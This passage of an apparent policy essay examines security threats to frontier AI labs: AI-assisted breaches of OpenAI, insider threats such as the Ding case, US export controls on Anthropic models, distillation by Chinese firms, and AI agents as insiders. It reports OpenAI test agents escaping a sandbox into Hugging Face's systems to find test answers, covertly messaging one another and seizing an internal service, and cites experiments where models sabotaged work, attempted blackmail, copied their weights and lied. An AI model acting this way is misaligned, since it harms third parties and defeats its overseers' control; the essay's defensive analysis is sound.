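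The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company had to replace them, and everyone who used its Mac apps had to update. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or reached customer data, its intellectual property or the systems that run its products. This is OpenAI's own account, although an outside forensics firm helped investigate. Nothing in it suggests that TeamPCP targeted OpenAI specifically.

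The security start-up Hacktron deliberately targeted OpenAI to test its security. Three researchers exploited a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-on system, then let them take over the account of an employee whose AI coding tool was connected to the company's private code. They used this access to propose a harmless change to the code and stopped there. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did not examine the source code and that the operation began on 23 July.

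The researchers got from the forum software to the repository in less than 72 hours, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*. Their AI use cost under $3,000. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid them $6,500. An intelligence service could have offered far more for the same access.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the operation a month earlier and relays a claim by the Wall Street Journal's sources that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". If so, three people without state backing came within reach of what Aschenbrenner, in 2024, most wanted to keep from China. However, none of the accounts mentions weights. The researchers also stopped so early that the test did not show whether OpenAI would have noticed somebody copying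 the code in bulk.

### What AI tools change

Hacktron's researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8 to help build an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's. Bradbury says that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the team used it to develop an attack overnight that got into OpenAI's forum.

These were skilled professionals, but two RAND studies looked at people with less skill. One, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally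 not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also got in the way, since the models turned down at least one request from half of the people with AI.

RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking. An important limit of these results is that nobody was defending the practice systems, whereas a frontier company has staff who watch for intruders and can use AI too.

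Real attackers have also begun to use agents. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that investigators recovered from a server involved in break-ins, with requests worded to look like authorised security tests. Anthropic, analysing how attackers use AI, found that the most technically sophisticated attackers are no longer the only ones who can carry out every stage of a cyberattack.

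This matters for any company that plans its defences by class of attacker. Hacktron's team was slightly larger than OC2 allows, but it reached OpenAI's private code in days and spent well under the OC2 budget of $10,000 on AI. This suggests that attackers with an OC2 budget can now do some of what used to require OC3. It does not prove that the security of OpenAI's weights is below SL3, since the researchers never tried to get them.

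AI is helping criminals catch up with states mainly in hacking. An agent can do the work of extra programmers searching for software flaws, but it is much less help in getting a spy hired or entering a building.

RAND defines SL3 by the attackers it should stop, so its list of measures for reaching SL3 can go out of date. RAND (2024) warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. A company that completed the whole list two years ago could have since fallen below SL3 without changing anything.

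Suppose, using invented figures, that a company faces 50 OC2 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the weights, and two OC3 attempts with a 2 per cent chance each. If the attempts are independent, its chance of losing the weights that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.98², or about 9 per cent. If AI tools make ten of the 50 OC2 attempts as likely to succeed as OC3 attempts, the chance nearly triples to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.98¹², or about 25 per cent, with no increase in the number of attempts.

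AI tools help states too, but they probably help amateurs and small gangs more, because China already had many skilled hackers. The tools therefore strengthen the case for defending against the attackers safety advocates fear, even if nothing about China changes.

They also make it harder to tell who did what. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target. If agents can follow an earlier intruder's trail, a company that has identified a lone hacker cannot assume that nobody else got in the same way.

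### Which defences stop them, and how they fail

Most defences against these attackers are ordinary. RAND singled out three steps from its weight-security framework that companies could take immediately: giving fewer people access, running an insider-threat programme, and having outsiders test their security. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that staff see only what they need at ISL3, along with checks on suppliers and a network divided into separate parts. The table does not cover insiders. The failures it lists come from the five incidents where one fits, and the rest are plausible examples.

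| Level | Measure | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Keep the weights only on secured servers | A partner or customer receives a copy, as with LLaMA and Miqu | The model appears on a file-sharing site |
| SL2 | Install software repairs promptly | A supplier has not passed the repair on; OpenAI's forum lacked one about a year old | An inventory finds the old version, or an intruder does |
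| SL2 | Have outsiders test the defences | The test leaves out some systems; OpenAI's bounty scheme excluded the forum software itself | Somebody outside the test finds the flaw |
| SL2 | Secure sign-in, with limits on what each account can reach | A sign-on system connects a public website to internal tools | An employee's account does something its owner did not ask for |
| SL3 | Give few people access to the weights | Temporary exceptions become permanent | The list of authorised people keeps growing |
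| SL3 | Let staff use the model only through software that resists copying | A maintenance tool bypasses that software | Unusually large amounts of data leave the servers |
| ISL3 | Check outside software before using it | Some computers lack the control, as in May 2026 | Malware on those computers starts collecting credentials |
| ISL3 | Restrict each insight to those who need it | Staff discuss designs in a widely shared forum, as in 2023 | A search of the forum turns up sensitive details |

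Several of these failures show up only after an attacker has got in, but a company can look for some of them beforehand. After an incident that preceded the TanStack attack, OpenAI had begun setting up employees' computers to block newly published packages, but the two infected machines had not yet received the new settings. A weekly count of the machines still waiting would have shown the gap. A company can also track how many people have access to the weights and how old its oldest unpatched software is.

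Monitoring can also fail by producing more alerts than analysts can read. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that when AI makes each attack cheaper, attackers can try more of a large company's exposed systems, and the analysts who review alerts are usually the first to be overwhelmed. A growing backlog of unread alerts is the warning sign. Automating some of the work may help. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman says the company is investing in security basics and in using its own models to secure its code.

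Hawks have reason to pay for these measures too, because a state will use a cheap route into a company if one is open.

### Would criminals want the weights?

A criminal gang may not have much reason to steal a frontier model. Running one takes expensive machines, and few buyers could use the file. A gang that wants help with hacking can pay for an account with an AI company and disguise its requests, or wait for freely downloadable models to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that these models were only about four months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In the TanStack attack, the malware targeted credentials, which criminals can use or sell far more easily than a model.

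Some people have also doubted that a theft would do much harm. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. She was talking about the models of 2024, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability since the institute began testing. When The Decoder reported this, it was unclear whether open models would match them.

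A gang can also make money from a stolen model without running it or finding a buyer. It can threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays, as ransomware gangs already do with stolen documents. If the developer refuses, the gang has a reason to leak the weights publicly, because future victims will pay only if they believe its threats.

Running a stolen model is also not very hard for someone who needs only one copy, and the Mistral leak showed that a compressed version may perform well. The four-month delay is less reassuring for biology, where defenders have no quick fix. Terrorists and people who think everyone should have the technology do not need to make a profit.

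The objection is right that criminals will go after passwords and customer data far more often than weights, so a company can expect fewer deliberate attempts on its models than one would guess from the number of gangs. But a gang that breaks in looking for passwords may come across a model, and it has little to lose by copying the file if it can.

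## Employees, recruited staff and AI agents as insiders

An employee who works on a model every day can copy or misuse it without breaking in. AI companies have begun hiring people to guard against this. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, after hiring 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22 in a year, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026). The head of the intelligence firm Strider thinks foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

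Spies are only one kind of insider, though, and a company that hires spy-catchers may still have little protection against the others.

### Four kinds of insider

Careless employees mean no harm, but they may install an infected software package, as happened on two OpenAI computers in 2026, or publish a file by mistake. The damage depends on who finds the mistake first, so people have reason to prevent it whether their goal is safety or national competition.

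Other employees leak or steal for private reasons, such as money, a grudge, a better job or a belief that everyone should have the technology. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme and received 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. People focused on safety worry most about employees who would publish a model because they think everyone should have it, while hawks worry more about those who would take secrets to a new job, if the employer is Chinese.

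A state can recruit an employee or get its own spy hired. Hawks fear this kind of insider most because the spy may keep stealing for years. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. The engineer, a Saudi national, had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had worked at Meta, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). The arrest doesn't prove that he is guilty or has links to any government. But if the accusation is true, a company that screened only for ties to China would have missed him.

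The device was in an executive conference room, where a listener could hear plans and perhaps research ideas but not copy any weights. Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

An executive could use a model for private ends without stealing it. He or she could order engineers to remove its safeguards or secretly train it to favour one person, or could put thousands of copies to work on gaining political power. Staff might mistake each step for an ordinary instruction. For people who fear an AI catastrophe, whoever causes it, this is a grave danger. People concerned mainly with national competition have less reason to think about it, because the model never leaves America.

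Executives can also steal secrets themselves. Peter Williams, an executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Huxiu's figure of about 90 per cent for the share of companies that ignore the risk of compromised executives is best treated as a guess. Huxiu argues more convincingly that security teams have no power to overrule the executives they work for.

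### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. The files described the systems Google uses to train large models, including its own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

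Ding was also building a career in China, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) recounts. While he was still at Google, the Chinese company Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models in China, and he applied for a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

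Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

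The judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed about China, and on 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence about what Ding had intended or known. He let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), but found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

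On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

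The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that Ding's alleged connections were to Chinese companies, not the Chinese state. That distinction was decisive in court, but it matters much less to someone concerned with national competition. If Zhisuan had succeeded, China would have gained a better way to train large models whether or not an official had asked for it. The theft matters less for safety, since Ding did not take a model.

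Ding seems to have started stealing only after he was hired. According to Reuters, prosecutors said the thefts began three years after he joined, when the Chinese company was courting him, so a background check in 2019 might well have found nothing. Google detected the copying and reported it, but the uploads had gone on for a year.

The threat of prison may not deter the next thief much either. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months for a theft with no stated link to a foreign government. Chenguang Gong, a dual US-Chinese citizen, was sentenced to 46 months for one count of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice, but he had taken missile-detection technology developed for the American government. An engineer who hopes to found a valuable AI company might accept the risk of a year in prison.

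### Six controls and what they cost research

A company can start by giving fewer people access to a model's weights. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 employees can copy the weights and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 50 employees, it is about 5 per cent. Cutting access reduces the risk from careless staff, thieves and recruits alike. It helps less against executives, who may be able to give themselves access.

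Restricting access to a model's internals hinders researchers who need to study, for instance, how it produces an answer or why its training went wrong. They have to wait for permission or ask somebody else to run the experiment. Restricting algorithmic insights hinders research even more, because researchers get ideas from hearing about each other's work, and teams that are sealed off from each other will repeat each other's mistakes.

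The next control is an interface that lets people use a model without copying it. A researcher sends requests or experiments to a secure server and receives only the results. Because the weights stay on the server, a careless employee can't leave them on a laptop, and a thief or recruited employee has to defeat the interface to steal them. But the interface can't stop an executive from misusing a model without copying it, or a researcher from remembering an idea. Researchers will also ask for exceptions until the company builds in support for unusual experiments. The engineers who maintain the servers may still need more direct access, so the company has to monitor them most closely.

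Requiring two people to approve any direct access to the weights is a strong defence against someone acting alone. In the example with 50 people, the chance that at least two of them become thieves in the same year is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for at least one. The true benefit is smaller, because a state that has recruited one employee can try to recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Two-person approval can also restrain an executive if the second person is free to refuse and doesn't depend on the executive for a job. Researchers lose time waiting for approval, especially when something breaks at night.

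Logging who did what rarely stops a theft by itself, but it can shorten one, and it lets a company repair a careless mistake before an outsider finds it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in any file. Such a log would also help expose an executive's private project, if someone the executive could not dismiss received it. Logging takes little of a researcher's time. The larger drawbacks are the loss of privacy and trust, and the wages of the people who read the logs. The logs will also contain secrets, so a company has to guard them.

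Vetting looks for signs that a person might steal or that a foreign government could put pressure on them. Just Security recommends stricter checks for people with more access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer questions about money and foreign influence similar to those for a security clearance, and the company would keep checking them after hiring.

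Vetting is mainly meant to catch planted and recruited staff, and people whose debts might tempt them. It reveals little about carelessness or about convictions that an employee forms later. It can also fail to catch spies. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency both held highly trusted positions while they spied for foreign governments.

Vetting slows research hiring and leads some candidates to go elsewhere. It is also legally difficult in California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, state law requires the candidate's written permission and lets the candidate request the report. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give their findings to a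 suspected spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting.

The last control is support for staff, which includes help with debts or illness, a fair way to settle grievances and someone to confide in. It works best against employees who might leak or steal for private reasons. It may also make it harder for foreign intelligence officers to recruit staff, because they look for people who are in trouble or resentful. Support hardly slows research, though a company will find it hard to prove that it has prevented anything. It can conflict with the other controls. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an inquiry into leaks, and that security officers recommend checks on employees' finances and social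 contacts and even lie detector tests. Staff who expect that treatment may not admit to a mistake or report a friend who needs help.

### The order to cut off foreigners

People focused on safety and those focused on national competition can agree on most of these controls, but they disagree more about whom to apply them to. Someone who wants to keep secrets from China may be tempted to concentrate on employees with ties to China, while someone who fears a dangerous model in anybody's hands has more reason to limit everyone, including the people in charge. In June 2026 the American government tried an approach much closer to screening by nationality.

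On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to supply them anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer that evening.

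The published reasons had little to do with insiders. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get round its safeguards. The government was also worried that a group linked to China had used Mythos 5, according to a source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had examined found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. No one publicly accused an Anthropic employee of anything, and the foreign staff lost access because of a rule meant to deal with outside users.

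Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of approved organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. None of these commitments specifically concerns foreign staff. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

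The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back, and it could send a similar letter to another company. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether and dropped the idea after companies objected. A court might not allow such controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

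### For and against screening by nationality

The case for screening by nationality is that a government has more power over its own citizens than over foreigners. It can threaten their relatives, offer them jobs at home or appeal to their patriotism. Nationality is also quicker to check than loyalty. American law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and defence contractors and chip makers have worked under this rule for decades.

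The main objection is that foreigners do much of the research. As of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. Of the researchers who published at major AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024, 38 per cent took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. China runs programmes to attract such researchers. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that it would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to go back to China, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). They would take their knowledge with them, which would undermine a policy meant to protect American know-how. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that the order, if applied as a general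 rule, could make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, given how many foreigners work on them.

A hawk might accept some loss of talent for a large enough gain in security. Suppose that 1,000 researchers can copy a model and 100 of them are Chinese nationals. One in 1,000 of the Chinese nationals is a spy for Beijing, and one in 10,000 of the others is. The expected number of spies is then 100 × 0.001 + 900 × 0.0001, or 0.19. Barring the Chinese nationals reduces it to 0.09, a cut of about half. Limiting access to 100 people with the same mix of nationalities instead reduces it to 0.019, a cut of 90 per cent.

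So even if Chinese nationals were ten times as likely to spy, limiting everyone's access would protect the weights better than a nationality rule, and no researcher would have to leave the company. It would also reduce the risk from leakers. Hawks seem to have a better argument for nationality screening if they care more about protecting algorithmic insights than weights, because a company can't confine its research ideas to 100 people and still expect a thousand to make progress.

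Screening by nationality would also have missed many known insiders. Levandowski stole from Google with no known backing from a foreign state, and Gong was an American citizen. A ban on Chinese nationals would have excluded Ding, but a review of his outside business activities might have done so without excluding anyone else.

Just Security proposes looking at what people do and whom they know. It draws on an American rule for military technology under which nationality alone does not bar certain foreign employees. Companies can instead check for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, or business and financial ties there. This seems fairer and more useful than a ban, though it would still weigh more heavily on people with family in China. Nationality would also still matter in some cases, because an American company may need a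 licence to give a particular Chinese national controlled technology, and the employee has to stay away from the work while officials consider the application. For military technology the policy is to refuse these licences, so a company might have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model.

None of this would restrain a chief executive. If the goal is safety, the company also needs rules that its leaders cannot waive. Nobody should be able to order a secret change to a model's training, and the people who review the logs should be able to report to the board or an outside authority. Such rules slow leaders who have to act quickly, which a hawk may dislike, but they would still help with national competition if an executive were selling secrets, as Williams did at L3Harris.

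Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear human extinction from AI might welcome the June order for a reason unrelated to theft, because it could slow development. But that benefit comes from switching the models off. A nationality rule may just move development elsewhere if researchers leave for companies abroad.

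### Why AI agents count as insiders

A company must let an AI agent read its code before the agent can repair it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat agents with this kind of access as possible insiders. Most of the paper concerns government agencies and their contractors, but the argument applies equally well to AI companies.

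The paper starts from the American government's definition of an insider threat, under which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Pistillo and colleagues take this to require that the insider has been trusted with something valuable and then does something damaging with it. The insider need not act with malice or even know that the action is harmful, so the definition can cover AI models without settling the disputed question of whether they can intend anything.

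AI models clearly meet the access condition for being insiders. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the American military's AI platform, and some models now run on classified networks. The evidence of damaging actions comes mostly from experiments, in which models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights to another machine, secretly gained access to forbidden tools and lied about what they had done. These tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that models may not act this way in ordinary use. An agent can also leak information by mistake, as a careless employee can.

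Most government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency can comply with them without checking its AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the harm it could do if testing and monitoring both failed.

They go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. An agent can work all night and exchange information with hundreds of copies of itself. If one copy has a fault, the others probably have it too, whereas one employee's disloyalty is little evidence that the rest of the staff are disloyal. An agent also has no career to protect and no fear of prison. But a company can test an agent thousands of times before trusting it, and can switch it off without a disciplinary hearing.

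### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from the publicly named model GPT-5.6 Sol.

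The agents were trying to do well on the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have material that would help, including the answers. To get it, they compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It says the agents stole code and internal information from Hugging Face, but does not report that they copied a frontier model's weights.

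There had been warnings for two months. In May, agents began leaving each other messages where OpenAI had not expected them to communicate. One of its teams noticed this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff investigated and decided that they did not need to stop the test. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

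Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that its models were probably responsible. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. In early July, the people in charge of incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating. A company that found two employees secretly messaging each other about how to get around its network controls would probably have reacted more strongly.

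This fits the idea of an insider fairly well. The agents used the tools and position OpenAI had given them inside its research environment to do things it had not authorised. It is much weaker evidence that AI models want to escape or harm anyone. OpenAI calls the behaviour a by-product of the agents' attempts to complete their tasks. It also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but companies test and use their newest models internally before release, when the usual safeguards may be off.

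### Do the controls for people work on agents?

Each of the six controls has a version for agents, and some of them work better on agents than on people.

| Control for people | Version for AI agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Give each agent only the files and tools its task requires | Agents may share what they have with one another |
| Use without copying | Keep agents on machines with no route to the weights or the internet | An agent that is good at hacking may find a route |
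| Approval by two people | Have a person approve each risky step | People tire of reading requests and start approving everything |
| Logging | Record every action and the agent's written reasoning | There is far too much for people to read |
| Vetting | Test the model in many staged situations | It may behave differently in real work, or after more training |
| Support for staff | Let the agent report that it cannot do a task | It may keep trying anyway |

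Of the defenses against human insiders, limiting access is the easiest to apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't resent being shut out, and a company can remove its permissions as soon as a task is finished. But an agent with narrow access is less useful, and somebody has to decide what access each one needs. Companies also have to consider outsiders who take over an agent. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's private code through an AI tool that an employee had connected to that code, so an agent can give outsiders an insider's access even when the model behaves as its developer intended.

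Approval by two people changes more for AI agents, because a copy of a model that reviews another copy's request may share the same fault, so the second approval adds little. A different model would be a better reviewer, and a person would be better still for the few steps that could expose the weights. Logging can reveal more about an agent than about an employee, because many models write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI plans more automated monitoring of this reasoning, but the monitoring may fail if the written reasoning leaves out what led to an action.

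OpenAI's report contains a good argument for extending support for staff to AI agents, although it seems the control least likely to carry over. In one of the May incidents, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get round the controls on its internet access. It might have stopped earlier if training had rewarded it for reporting the problem. An employee under pressure to meet an impossible target may break rules for much the same reason.

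The two goals also favor different approaches to agents. Hawks want American companies to use agents for research as quickly as possible, since the time saved is part of the lead over China. Safety advocates have more reason to accept delays while people check what the agents are doing. But hawks also lose if an agent puts a company's secrets on the public internet, where Chinese intelligence can find them without recruiting anyone.

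## Chinese state espionage and large-scale copying of model outputs

Hawks often describe three things as Chinese theft: stealing weights, stealing algorithmic insights, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China would gain something different from each, and the public evidence against the Chinese state is much weaker than the evidence against Chinese companies.

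### What connects each kind of copying to China

| | Chinese state | Chinese companies | No known link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | No confirmed public case | No confirmed public case | The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, which people in China could download |
| Stealing insights and other know-how | Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, which a judge overturned | Ding's own start-up in China | The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 |
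| Distillation | Probable awareness, some use of the results | Six companies named by American agencies | Academics and American developers, often with permission |

A state would keep a theft of weights secret, and China has the skill to attempt one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon breached major American telephone companies. China also has a motive. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to overtake America by legitimate means alone. Ability and motive justify precautions, but they don't prove that a theft has happened.

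Evidence about insights is also thin. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gave three examples of stolen AI trade secrets: the OpenAI hack, the Ding case, and an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. The Mercor hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training advanced models. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, does not identify them. Much of what Ding took concerned Google's chips, so even his case is only partly about algorithms.

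The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is much stronger, and some of it suggests links to the state. According to CNAS, a House committee found that large resellers of access to American models send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which have links to the state. The Jamestown Foundation, another think tank, found Chinese research papers on distilling models without being noticed, many by researchers affiliated with the military or the defence industry. The army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a model from DeepSeek, one of the companies that practise distillation. None of this shows that the government ordered the companies to distil American models.

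Distillation is the best-documented kind of copying, but it gives the copier the least. It is well documented partly because distillers have to send their requests to the victim, which can count them and publish the total, whereas a company may never detect a spy. Ranking the threats by the number of public accusations would therefore put distillation first simply because it is easier to detect.

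### How a company distils a model

A developer sends prompts, such as programming tasks, to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to imitate the rest. CNAS describes three other ways to use a teacher. The developer can trick the teacher into revealing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, and train the student on that. The developer can also have the teacher remove errors from other training data, or grade the student's attempts at hard problems so that the student learns by trial and error.

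Distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. The American companies object to rivals using their models to build competing ones, which their terms of service forbid. Toner calls this a breach of contract. CNAS thinks some of the methods, such as using fraudulent credentials, are probably also crimes.

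American companies restrict access from China, so customers there buy it through "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests through servers elsewhere, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. The largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. Another lists banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Many customers only want help with coding or translation, and the distillers' requests are hard to pick out among theirs.

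In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

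| Company | Period alleged | American models allegedly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

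The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weak claim, because a government can be aware of something without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results, and Chinese officials could hardly have missed Anthropic's public accusations in February. Awareness suggests that the Chinese government has chosen not to stop the distillation, but it doesn't make the distillation state espionage.

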